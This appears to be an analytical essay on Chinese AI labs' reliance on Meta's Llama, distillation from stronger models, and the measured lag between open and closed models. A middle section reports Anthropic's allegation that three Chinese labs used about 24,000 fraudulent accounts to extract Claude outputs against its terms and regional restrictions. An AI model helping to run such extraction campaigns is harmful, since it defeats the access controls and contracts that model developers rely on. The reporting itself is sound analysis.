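C-Eval questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 percent, and the original LLaMA scored barely higher. Further training raised the Chinese score by about ten points, while the English score fell slightly and the mathematics score fell by nearly half. Baichuan's models did much better in Chinese, which suggests why a well-funded Chinese company would train its own. But they also used far more compute than Chinese-Alpaca-Plus, so the table doesn't show that starting from LLaMA was a poor use of a small budget.

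Another reason was the vocabulary, which comes with the weights. LLaMA's training data was almost all English, and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, split Chinese into very small pieces. On Yang and colleagues' test text, Llama 2's tokenizer needed about twice as many tokens as Baichuan's. Running costs rise with the number of tokens, so a company with many Chinese users would have paid more for as long as it used Meta's tokenizer.

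### The dispute over Yi-34B

01.AI's Yi-34B reached the top of a ranking of open models soon after its release. Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent investor and former head of Google in China, had founded the company earlier that year, and investors already valued it at a billion dollars. Then a developer using the name ehartford wrote on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that Yi used "exactly Llama's architecture except for two tensors renamed". The two tensors, which are blocks of numbers in the model, belonged to the steps that rescale values within each layer. He asked 01.AI to use Llama's names for them because a great deal of existing software relied on those names.

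His tone was friendly, and he began by thanking 01.AI for an excellent model. But Chinese media criticised the company, and some participants in the thread accused it of concealment, arguing that it had renamed the tensors to escape Meta's licence. That licence required companies with over 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and prohibited the use of Llama materials to improve other models. It would cover Yi only if 01.AI had used Meta's code as well as the published design. A member of the Hugging Face team replied that the site's own code for running Llama was not subject to Meta's licence, so using Llama's tensor names would not bring Yi under it.

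01.AI first told Chinese outlets that it had based the design on the proven structure of GPT, according to TechNode (2023). Richard Lin, its open-source director, then apologised in the thread, writing that the team had renamed parts of the code during training experiments and forgotten to change them back. The company also denied intending to hide the model's origins, in a reply carried by South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. The same article identified the developer who had started the thread as a researcher named Hartford, who called sharing architectures normal and said that models with the same architecture could have learned from completely different data.

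The argument reached a wider public on 21 February 2024, when the New York Times published an article on China's dependence on American AI technology. "Some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from LLaMA," the article said, adding that Lee's company had built on Meta's technology by "training its system with new data to make it more powerful". Lee maintained that 01.AI had followed standard industry practice.

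The first of those sentences is true, as 01.AI's technical report confirmed two weeks later. The second is false, because it describes continued training of Meta's model, which did not happen. EleutherAI attributed the mistake to a misreading of the Hugging Face thread, in which a request for compatible names was mistaken for the discovery of a copied model. It also pointed out that Meta, like most developers of open models, had not released its training data or software, so 01.AI had to build its own. EleutherAI concluded that Yi was no more built on Llama 2 than on other language models, including some that were never released.

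EleutherAI is right about the weights, but it goes too far in suggesting that Llama's design was no help because it contained no secrets. Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer, and most of them don't work. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) cites a study by Narang and colleagues that tested many of these changes in the same program and found that most brought no improvement. Meta showed other developers which few changes it had kept, and that they worked together at scale. 01.AI thanked the Transformer and Llama communities for reducing the effort needed to build a model from scratch.

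01.AI would have had much of that help even if Meta had kept the weights private, because Meta had described the architecture in a paper. Releasing the weights mainly added compatible software and a community of users. Meta benefited too. By late 2023 a Chinese competitor had to adopt Llama's names or see fewer people use its model, and tools written for either model could work with both.

### The warning to Premier Li Qiang

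Some people in China also thought domestic developers relied heavily on Llama, and saw this as a weakness. In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, and state television broadcast some of the slides he saw there. According to the South China Morning Post, the slides cited "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" because most domestic language models were built on Llama. The slides also described China's dozens of domestic chip designs as incompatible with one another, which made it "very unstable" to train models with 100 billion weights.

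In *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned*, Mendoza (2024) attributes the warning to the academy's researchers. But the broadcast did not identify the warning's author, and the slides bore the logo of Zhipu AI, a start-up close to the academy. Zhipu confirmed only that it had been present. It had built its own model with about 100 billion weights, so it stood to gain if the premier saw Llama-based competitors as a national problem.

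The slides are also as ambiguous as the New York Times about what "built on" means. China had more than 200 language models at the time. Most could have been fine-tuned copies of Llama, models that shared only its architecture, or a mixture, and the published accounts don't distinguish between these. Counting models also gives a small company's chatbot as much weight as Alibaba's best system. The presentation is good evidence that reliance on Llama was common and that people with access to the premier were worried about it, but it does little to show that China's strongest laboratories needed Llama.

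In December 2025, Stanford HAI cited DeepSeek's R1, released ten months after the premier's visit, as the sign that the best Chinese models had outgrown this early reliance. DeepSeek had departed from Llama's design sooner. In May 2024, less than six months after DeepSeek LLM, it released DeepSeek-V2 with its own attention mechanism. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with the founder, Liang Wenfeng, this mechanism needed only 5 to 13 percent as much memory as the common design. DeepSeek charged about a seventh of the cost of using the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.

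The interviewer observed that most Chinese companies simply copied Llama's current architecture, and Liang thought this reasonable for a company that wanted a product quickly. DeepSeek wanted to build more capable models with limited resources, and he estimated that Llama's structure was two generations behind the international frontier in training efficiency and running cost. On this view, a company that keeps copying an open model also inherits its inefficiencies, which are a particular problem for companies that cannot freely buy chips. Still, DeepSeek itself started from Llama's design, and having a ready-made design may have freed its researchers to work on a replacement.

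Ordinary programmers relied on Llama for longer. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Chinese coders turned to open models, which were mostly Meta's at the time, according to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025).

Llama's code is still widely reused in software for running language models. Türkoğlu examined the model code in Hugging Face's transformers library and found 288 core blocks that one model's code takes from another's. Llama supplies 80 of them, to 47 architectures. DeepSeek-V3 comes second with 13 and a Qwen3 model third with 12, so other models' code now borrows from Chinese models as well. Apart from an optional setting, the code for Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones. Since about 2024, however, the library's maintainers have written new models as edits of old ones, which inflates the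 count. As Türkoğlu stresses, the count measures code reuse, not influence on design, and two changed lines can matter a great deal in training.

### ChatBIT

The best-known case of a Chinese group using Llama's weights came from military research. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported on a June 2024 paper in which six researchers from three institutions described a chatbot they had built, called ChatBIT (reproduced in Daily Maverick, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, 2024). Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

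ChatBIT's developers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, from one of the generations Meta released in 2023, on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. If the dialogues averaged a thousand tokens each, they totaled 100 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the trillion Meta used to train the first LLaMA of that size. Meta therefore did nearly all the computing behind ChatBIT, the reverse of the situation with Yi.

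The researchers wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and answer questions about military matters. Nover's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* also lists strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, but these were hopes for later versions. According to EM360Tech's *Chinese researchers used Meta Llama to develop AI model for military use* (2024), the researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were nearly 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's. They did not explain how they had measured this, and a percentage of capability has no fixed meaning. They also left open whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

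Meta told Reuters that military use violated its terms and that it had taken action against the developers, but didn't say what action. It also said the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American open model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. China's spending doesn't show whether Llama helped these researchers. The model's age is a better argument that it mattered little. By September 2023, nine months before the ChatBIT paper, anyone in China could download Baichuan 2. In Baichuan's comparison, it scored 58 percent on Chinese exam questions, against 28.5 and 35.8 percent for the two Llama models of the same size. The researchers chose Llama even though they had a better domestic substitute, at least for general work in Chinese. They may have started before the Chinese models came out, or found more tools and instructions for Llama.

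The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) similarly argued that the PLA gained little from this old 13-billion-weight model, because DeepSeek-V2.5 already rivalled the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on most benchmarks. But it warned that Meta intended to keep releasing stronger models, and that a sufficiently capable one could let China reach the frontier overnight. The article also pointed out that Meta had only just exempted the US military and its contractors from the licence's ban on military use, which for at least five months had restrained American forces more effectively than Chinese ones.

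William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that the United States could shut China out. "Can you keep them (China) out of the cookie jar? No," he told Reuters, as printed in Pakistan Today. His reason was that leading Chinese and American scientists work closely together, which they could still do if Meta stopped publishing weights. Members of Congress concluded the opposite and cited ChatBIT to support new restrictions.

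### Sarah Wynn-Williams's testimony

On 9 April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), told a US Senate subcommittee that Llama had aided Chinese military AI and contributed to DeepSeek's success. She said that the company had begun briefing Chinese officials on emerging technologies, including AI, in 2015 to help China outcompete American firms. She described a "straight line" from those briefings to the military use of Llama.

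Wynn-Williams left Facebook in 2017, almost six years before the first LLaMA. She could testify from experience about the company's dealings with Beijing while she was there, but not about how DeepSeek trained its models. The link between the briefings and ChatBIT is also weak, because by 2023 anyone could obtain the weights, so the PLA's researchers didn't need help from Meta's executives.

Sarah Wynn-Williams's testimony about DeepSeek was partly right. The company's first language model followed Llama's design, and some of the small distilled versions of R1 were built on Llama's weights. The full R1, the model that alarmed Washington, was built on DeepSeek's own V3, which used an architecture DeepSeek had introduced with V2. Meta's spokesman called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and said that Meta did not operate its services in China. His statement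 addressed her account of Meta's ambitions in China but not how much DeepSeek's models owed to Llama.

### How much time Llama saved

Chinese developers clearly used Llama, and in 2023 many depended on it for a design, software or the model itself. It is much harder to say how many months this saved them.

The training run is the easiest part to estimate. Yang and colleagues report using 1,024 Nvidia A800 processors at more than 180 trillion operations a second, which I take to be the rate per processor.

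At that speed, training the 13-billion-weight Baichuan 2 would have taken just under two weeks using the whole cluster, so starting from finished weights could have saved only a few weeks of machine time for a model of this size. Collecting data, writing training software and running failed experiments probably took far longer. No Chinese developer has published how long this work took, or how long it would have taken without Llama to consult.

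Some Chinese laboratories were already well advanced in developing large models when LLaMA appeared. Zhipu had helped build one with 130 billion parameters in 2022. According to the release history in Stanford HAI's brief, Alibaba unveiled its first Qwen model on 11 April 2023, less than seven weeks after Meta announced LLaMA. Alibaba must have begun before LLaMA appeared, because seven weeks is very little time to plan, train and test a large model. It could still have used LLaMA's design in the versions it released that September.

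Developers who wanted finished weights had fewer alternatives. Other open models existed by May 2023, but in Baichuan's tests of 7-billion-weight models, MPT and Falcon scored 28 and 26 percent on English exam questions, close to what guessing would score, while LLaMA scored 35. LLaMA was probably the best starting point for these developers until Baichuan and Alibaba released stronger Chinese models, which they had done by September 2023. For up to seven months, then, Meta's release gave them something they could not easily get elsewhere. Those seven months do not measure the time LLaMA saved, because without it the Chinese models might also have arrived later.

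## How much a rival saves by using another developer's model

The history of Yi and Qwen doesn't show how much Llama saved their developers, because nobody trained the same models without drawing on Llama. Researchers can measure such savings on a smaller scale by training one model with help from another developer's model and a similar one without it, then comparing their scores or the amount of training each needed to reach the same score. These experiments measure savings in tokens and processor-hours, which can't be converted precisely into months, and most of the models involved are far from the frontier.

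### Distilling R1 into Qwen and Llama

DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment of this kind with R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek had trained R1 to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks its answers, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. The company then tested whether smaller models could gain the same skill by training them on R1's output.

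DeepSeek gave problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, to a version of R1 from partway through its training. It sampled several solutions to each problem and kept those that were correct, readable and in a single language. This produced about 600,000 worked solutions. With another 200,000 examples of tasks such as writing and translation, the dataset came to roughly 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen models and two Llama models on it, going through the data two or three times, and used no reinforcement learning on them.

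The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt. AIME is a competition for strong American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
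| Distilled, 70 billion weights | Llama 3.3 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| Distilled, 32 billion | Qwen2.5 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 14 billion | Qwen2.5 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | none | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

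The smallest model kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 36 percent of its score on AIME. On GPQA, it scored not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. Science questions depend on knowing facts, and a small model can probably store fewer of them. The choice of starting model also mattered. The 32-billion-weight Qwen did slightly better on AIME than a Llama more than twice its size.

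Fine-tuning for two or three passes over the data used 9 to 13 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1. Producing the dataset took 5,000 processor-hours, which DeepSeek values at $10,000. The reinforcement learning for R1 and its experimental predecessor took 142,000 processor-hours, not counting the training of V3.

DeepSeek also tested whether the 32-billion-weight Qwen could have reached the same level without training on R1's solutions. It trained that model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts. The resulting model solved 47.0 percent of the AIME problems, against 72.6 percent for the distilled version, and also scored lower on MATH-500 (91.6 percent) and GPQA (55.0 percent). The distilled model had trained on about a sixth as many solutions, which R1 had already worked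 out. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond what existing models can do may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The six student models started from weights that Alibaba and Meta had released, and were then trained on text that R1 generated. Only the first step required anyone to release weights. A customer of a closed model could have collected the same kind of text, provided that the model showed its reasoning.

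### What finished weights save

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, measured the value of the weights themselves. They pruned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, cutting it to roughly half its size, and trained what was left on ordinary web text. For comparison, they trained a model of the same shape on the same text, starting from random weights. They tried several ways of pruning, including making every layer narrower and removing half of the layers. The scores below are averages over eight tests of common sense, reading and fairly basic science.

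| Training tokens | Narrower layers, random start | Narrower layers, Meta's weights | Fewer layers, random start | Fewer layers, Meta's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 55.5 | 68.6 | 55.5 | 64.1 |
| 50 billion | 59.0 | 70.1 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| 250 billion | 67.4 | 71.1 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| 500 billion | 68.5 | 72.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |

With narrower layers, the model built from Meta's weights scored as well after 30 billion tokens as a model trained from a random start did after 500 billion, or about seventeen times fewer tokens. Removing layers does more damage than narrowing them, and the saving was much smaller. With layers removed, the model built from Meta's weights did slightly better after 250 billion tokens than the one trained from a random start did after 500 billion.

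The advantage also shrank as training went on, from 13 points to under 4 for the model with narrower layers. A university group that can train on only 30 billion tokens therefore gains far more from a released model than a company that plans to train on trillions. The advantage was also smaller for smaller students. In a parallel test, in which the researchers trained the original model themselves, removing about 80 percent of the weights by cutting layers left no advantage.

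In the same parallel test, Xu, Lu and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens, narrowed it, and trained the smaller version on 50 billion more. It scored 66.3 percent, while a small model trained from the start on all 250 billion tokens scored 67.5 percent. Some other ways of cutting the large model kept a slight edge over training from the start, but in general a developer saves little by shrinking a large model if it has to pay to train that model first. A rival that downloads the large model saves a great deal because someone else has already paid for that training.

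Average scores on easy tests can hide what a shrunken model has lost. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined a publicly available version of Llama 3.1 that had half its layers removed and was then distilled from the full model on about 94 billion tokens. It solved 23.9 percent of a set of school mathematics problems and 15.3 percent of a set of programming tasks, or 49 and 34 percent of the original model's scores. Further fine-tuning on selected data might have restored some of this loss. *UniComp* (2026) estimates that the whole procedure for producing this model and its narrower counterpart, using 194 billion tokens in all, would take 2.3 to 7.5 days on about 256 Nvidia H100 processors.

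Mistral got better results with far more data. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the company cut its own 24-billion-weight model successively to 14, 8 and 3 billion weights, using the original as the teacher. Training the smaller models took 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. Yet the 8-billion-weight version scored about the same as the Qwen3 model of that size on a broad knowledge test (79.3 against 79.4 percent) and higher in mathematics (62.6 against 57.6). Mistral owned the original model, but a rival with the same weights could have used the same method.

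Those token counts exaggerate the saving, because the teacher has to process every token as well. Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running one takes about two. With 8 billion weights in the student and 24 billion in the teacher, running the teacher therefore takes as much compute as training the student, so a twelvefold saving in tokens becomes a sixfold saving in compute. For the 3-billion-weight student, the compute saving would be little more than threefold. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of distillation from the effects of everything else Mistral did differently from Alibaba, including its choice of data.

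Techniques for reusing models are improving as well, which makes already public weights more valuable. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025), from Nvidia, reports producing models with 6 and 9 billion parameters from a 12-billion-parameter model using 110 billion training tokens, about a seventh of what an earlier method needed.

In all these experiments the product is smaller than its parent, and usually weaker. Mistral's 14-billion-weight model outscored its parent in mathematics, 67.6 to 55.8 percent, presumably because of newer training data, but the parent was itself a mid-sized model. The experiments are good evidence that a release makes it much cheaper to produce a decent small model, but they provide very little evidence about whether it helps anyone build a new frontier model.

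### Making up for a tenfold difference in compute

For laboratories that want to compete at the frontier, the savings matter mainly because they have less compute than the leaders. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap at about tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI's advantage was even larger. The essay considers three ways a laboratory with less compute might compensate: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps that laboratory more than the leaders, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the tenfold difference in compute unchanged.

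Scarcity pushes laboratories to be inventive, and DeepSeek produced several widely admired techniques. But testing ideas takes compute, and most of the compute AI companies buy goes to experiments. The leading laboratories can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around 350,000 dollars a year, compared with 100,000 to 200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch sees no reason to expect poorer laboratories to invent more than richer ones, and suspects they will invent less.

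Copying is easier to document. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. In biology, a small academic team came fairly close to matching DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information about how it worked. But a laboratory that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Leaders also learn from their followers, and laboratories that release their models are the easiest to learn from. Epoch adds that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying could replace research.

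Training on a stronger model's outputs looks more promising for rivals, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI estimates from the R1 results that a distilled Qwen model reached its GPQA score with several times less pre-training compute than it would otherwise have needed, and its MATH score with at least hundreds of times less. The gap between these estimates suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability. Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, a fully open American model trained partly by distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one of the reasons. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they learn from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

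Epoch offers what it calls a weak guess that distillation gives severalfold savings, which would narrow a tenfold difference but not close it. It lists several limits. Abilities are harder to transfer to smaller student models, as the R1 table shows. Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. Leading developers can withhold their best models. A laboratory that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

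Even "severalfold" may overstate the saving across a laboratory's whole budget. Suppose a company spends 70 percent of its compute budget on experiments and 30 percent on its final training run, and a teacher model makes the final run five times cheaper. Total spending falls by only 24 percent. The saving is larger if the teacher also makes some of the experiments unnecessary, as a good source of training data might. But the saving on one training run can't be compared directly with a tenfold difference in total spending.

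Epoch also describes the R1 experiment as training on the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which would have required access to its weights or something close to that. But DeepSeek's paper describes plain fine-tuning on text. The result is therefore more relevant to closed models, because their customers receive text.

### What rivals take from closed models

Some of the strongest evidence that outputs are valuable comes from companies' complaints of theft. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using its Claude models to train their own. It said the three had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it bars customers from using Claude to train competing models.

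| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and account data, and that other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic released a new model while it was still watching MiniMax's activity, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to that model. If this is right, MiniMax thought the newest closed model was worth considerable trouble, even though it could have downloaded open ones.

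OpenAI had made a similar accusation a year earlier, after the release of R1, when it said DeepSeek had extracted the hidden reasoning of its models. It repeated the accusation in a memo to a US House committee in February 2026.

In a partial response, DeepSeek said in a revised version of the R1 paper that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. None of the three companies has confirmed Anthropic's account, and outsiders can't check the numbers because Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records. A memo from Fudan University portrays American policy as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, in line with American interests. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusations in a long-running argument over what separates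 fraud from normal industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when a developer applies it to its own models.

### How much the extracted data helps

Anthropic says the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, is more sceptical. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, he estimated that an exchange might contain 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. The corresponding fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but was not crucial to how good the Chinese models became.

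He calls the effect negligible for DeepSeek. At his rates, 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens. That is not far short of the 4.3 billion DeepSeek used to turn Qwen and Llama into reasoning models, so a small dataset can clearly matter. But those models had never learned to reason at length. DeepSeek had already built R1, so it would learn much less from a similar quantity of another model's answers. In some of its requests, it also only asked Claude to grade work.

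Lambert's emphasis has varied. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, published six days before Anthropic's accusations, Lambert (2026) attributed a large part of open models' ability to keep up to constant distillation from the best closed ones. He added that distillation was becoming less relevant as reinforcement learning grew in importance. The two judgments are compatible if distillation mattered a great deal in 2024 and less by 2026, but nobody has measured its effect in either period.

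The decline is due to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by making its own attempts and finding out which ones work. Generating those attempts accounts for most of the cost, and another model's attempts are no substitute. Lambert's later *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* says that laboratories mainly use a teacher's outputs at an earlier stage, to give the model a first idea of how to approach a task. This helps most when a laboratory enters a field where it has little data of its own. Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. The student model still needs a lot of data filtering and reinforcement learning afterward.

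The strongest model is often not the best teacher. According to Lambert, the teams behind the leading fully open training recipes have struggled to benefit from switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model sometimes works best. Mistral also found that its small models gained nothing from a stronger teacher during their main training, though they did in the later stages. These findings weaken the idea that a rival's progress depends on access to the latest closed model, although MiniMax's quick switch suggests that at least one company disagreed.

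### What open weights add to API access

A rival that can already collect a closed model's outputs gains more from an open model because it can also use the weights as a starting point, which accounts for the largest savings in the pruning experiments. It can also read the full reasoning of R1 and most other open reasoning models. Closed developers often hide their models' reasoning, and Interconnects suggests that Google began hiding Gemini's partly because it feared distillation.

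The downloader also gets the teacher's token probabilities. Lambert points out that the original form of distillation, which uses these probabilities, is impossible with closed models because their APIs don't expose enough of them. The probabilities are especially useful in a newer method called on-policy distillation, in which the student generates an answer and the teacher scores each token. This gives the student detailed feedback on its own mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning would show only whether the final answer was right. Laboratories often use several of their own specialised models as teachers. A competitor's model is harder to use as a teacher if its vocabulary differs from the student's, because the two models' probabilities then refer to different tokens.

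For companies that respect contracts, the main difference between open-weight and closed models may be legal. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that trained its Inkling model independently but began the fine-tuning with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The terms for GPT and Claude forbid equivalent use, so an American laboratory could lawfully learn from a Chinese model but not from the leading American ones. If some of Kimi's abilities came from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, Thinking Machines acquired them indirectly through Kimi.

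Released weights have also given researchers a common model to experiment on. According to Lambert, when Llama was the best open model, researchers in both the United States and China did their experiments on it, and the findings influenced later models from many developers. Qwen now has that role. The savings estimates in this section exclude these benefits, which go to everyone who reads the papers.

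An open model has one disadvantage for a rival, though: the rival has to find the hardware to run it, while a customer of a closed model uses the developer's processors. Lambert calls distillation through an API a shortcut to more compute, since getting around a ban on an API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. DeepSeek needed 5,000 processor-hours to produce 4.3 billion tokens of usable data with a model of R1's size. At that rate, 150 billion tokens would take about 174,000 processor-hours, more than all the reinforcement learning behind R1, and 400 billion would take 465,000. The actual number would probably be lower, because a coding model only has to read much of the text in an exchange. A rival could also pay a cloud company to run the open model, if the company has processors to spare.

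### If access to closed models tightens

Anthropic has responded to the alleged campaigns by improving detection, checking new accounts more strictly and sharing information with other laboratories. The newsletter Interconnects doubts that any company can fully prevent distillation while it sells API access. Interconnected, a different newsletter, expects that ending the practice for good would temporarily set back some Chinese laboratories. Independent ones would suffer most, because large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

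Blocking distillation would make open releases more valuable to the laboratories that had relied on it, because in Commey's formula a laboratory that loses a route finds substitutes at a lower rate. If distillation and the laboratory's own research each succeed at a rate of once a year, blocking distillation raises what an open release adds after a year from 0.14 to 0.37 of the ability's value. Developers that restrict their APIs to slow down rivals therefore have more reason to worry about what other developers release.

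How much a new open model helps a rival depends on which ones are already available. By early 2026 nearly all of the most capable open models came from China, so a Chinese laboratory cut off from Claude could use those instead. Restricting access to Claude would therefore make Chinese releases more valuable to Chinese laboratories first. Another American release would add little unless it was stronger than the Chinese models or had been trained in ways they had not.

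The supply of chips limits all of these strategies. Chinese companies have obtained some of theirs abroad. Quartz (2026) reported on whether firms operating in countries such as Malaysia had acquired Nvidia's newest chips through subsidiaries without the required licences. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau stated in guidance of 31 May 2026 that chips for companies headquartered in China need a licence even when the buyer is located elsewhere (BIS, 2026).

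Anthropic argues that chip controls limit distillation as well as a lab's own training, because extracting a model's abilities on a large scale takes advanced chips. Lambert describes API distillation as a shortcut to compute, which suggests that it could help a lab make up for a shortage of chips, though the lab would still have to train a student model on the data it collects.

Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in whether a company can compete at the frontier. It thinks Chinese labs are unlikely to gain much ground in the next two or three years because of export controls and the difficulty of quickly expanding China's own chip production, though they could still get more compute by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud.

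## Measurements of the gap between open and closed models

Differences in test scores can be converted into months because every model has a release date, whereas savings in tokens and processor-hours cannot. Several groups have used scores to estimate how far open models trail closed ones. Their estimates for 2026 range from just over one month to ten. Releasing a model is only one of the things that can change this lag.

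### From scores to months

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and it scored higher on several benchmarks than any earlier model. DeepSeek's R1 matched a number of those scores on 20 January 2025, so on those tests the best open model was 130 days, or 4.3 months, behind.

Researchers compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks in 2026 and measured about 110 lags like this one. They divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and timed how long the first open model took to follow the first closed model past each step. Few benchmarks cover every major model, so the researchers discarded a step if a missing model would probably have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7 first judged which steps to discard, and the researchers overruled it in some cases where they thought it had discarded too much.

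The 4.3 months could describe either September 2024 or January 2025. They are a forward-looking gap if counted from September, meaning the time open models need to match the best closed model available that month. If counted back from January, they are a backward-looking gap, the time since closed models were as good as January's best open model. *Agreements Have a Clock* calls the forward-looking gap the catch-up time and the backward-looking gap the calendar lag.

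Only the backward-looking gap, from an open model's release back to that of the closed model it matches, can be measured at the time, and nearly all published estimates are of this kind. Plotting each lag at the closed model's release date would also make recent gaps look too short, because open models have so far matched only the recent closed models that were easiest to match.

The two gaps differ when one side improves faster than the other. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes trends fitted to METR's data. In these trends, task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, and open models are 4.4 months behind. In 4.4 months, closed models' task length grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. Open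 models' task length would grow by the same factor in 3.1 months, so on these trends the forward-looking gap is shorter.

### Estimates up to July 2026

Epoch AI publishes the most widely quoted measurements of the gap. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from models tested on different benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed closed models by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points on the index.

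The four-month estimate depends on a generous definition of a tie. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

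For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, above GPT-5 (August 2025) but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025). Under the stricter rule, it was therefore at least five months behind at release, and the gap grew by a day for every day without a stronger open model.

Epoch AI also compared the best Chinese models with the best American ones and found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open, but their average lag is longer than the three months for open models in general, partly because the Chinese series leaves out Meta's and Mistral's models, which were among the best open ones in 2023 and early 2024. The Chinese series also counts two models as level only if their scores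 are within one point, which is usually stricter than the 5 percent rule.

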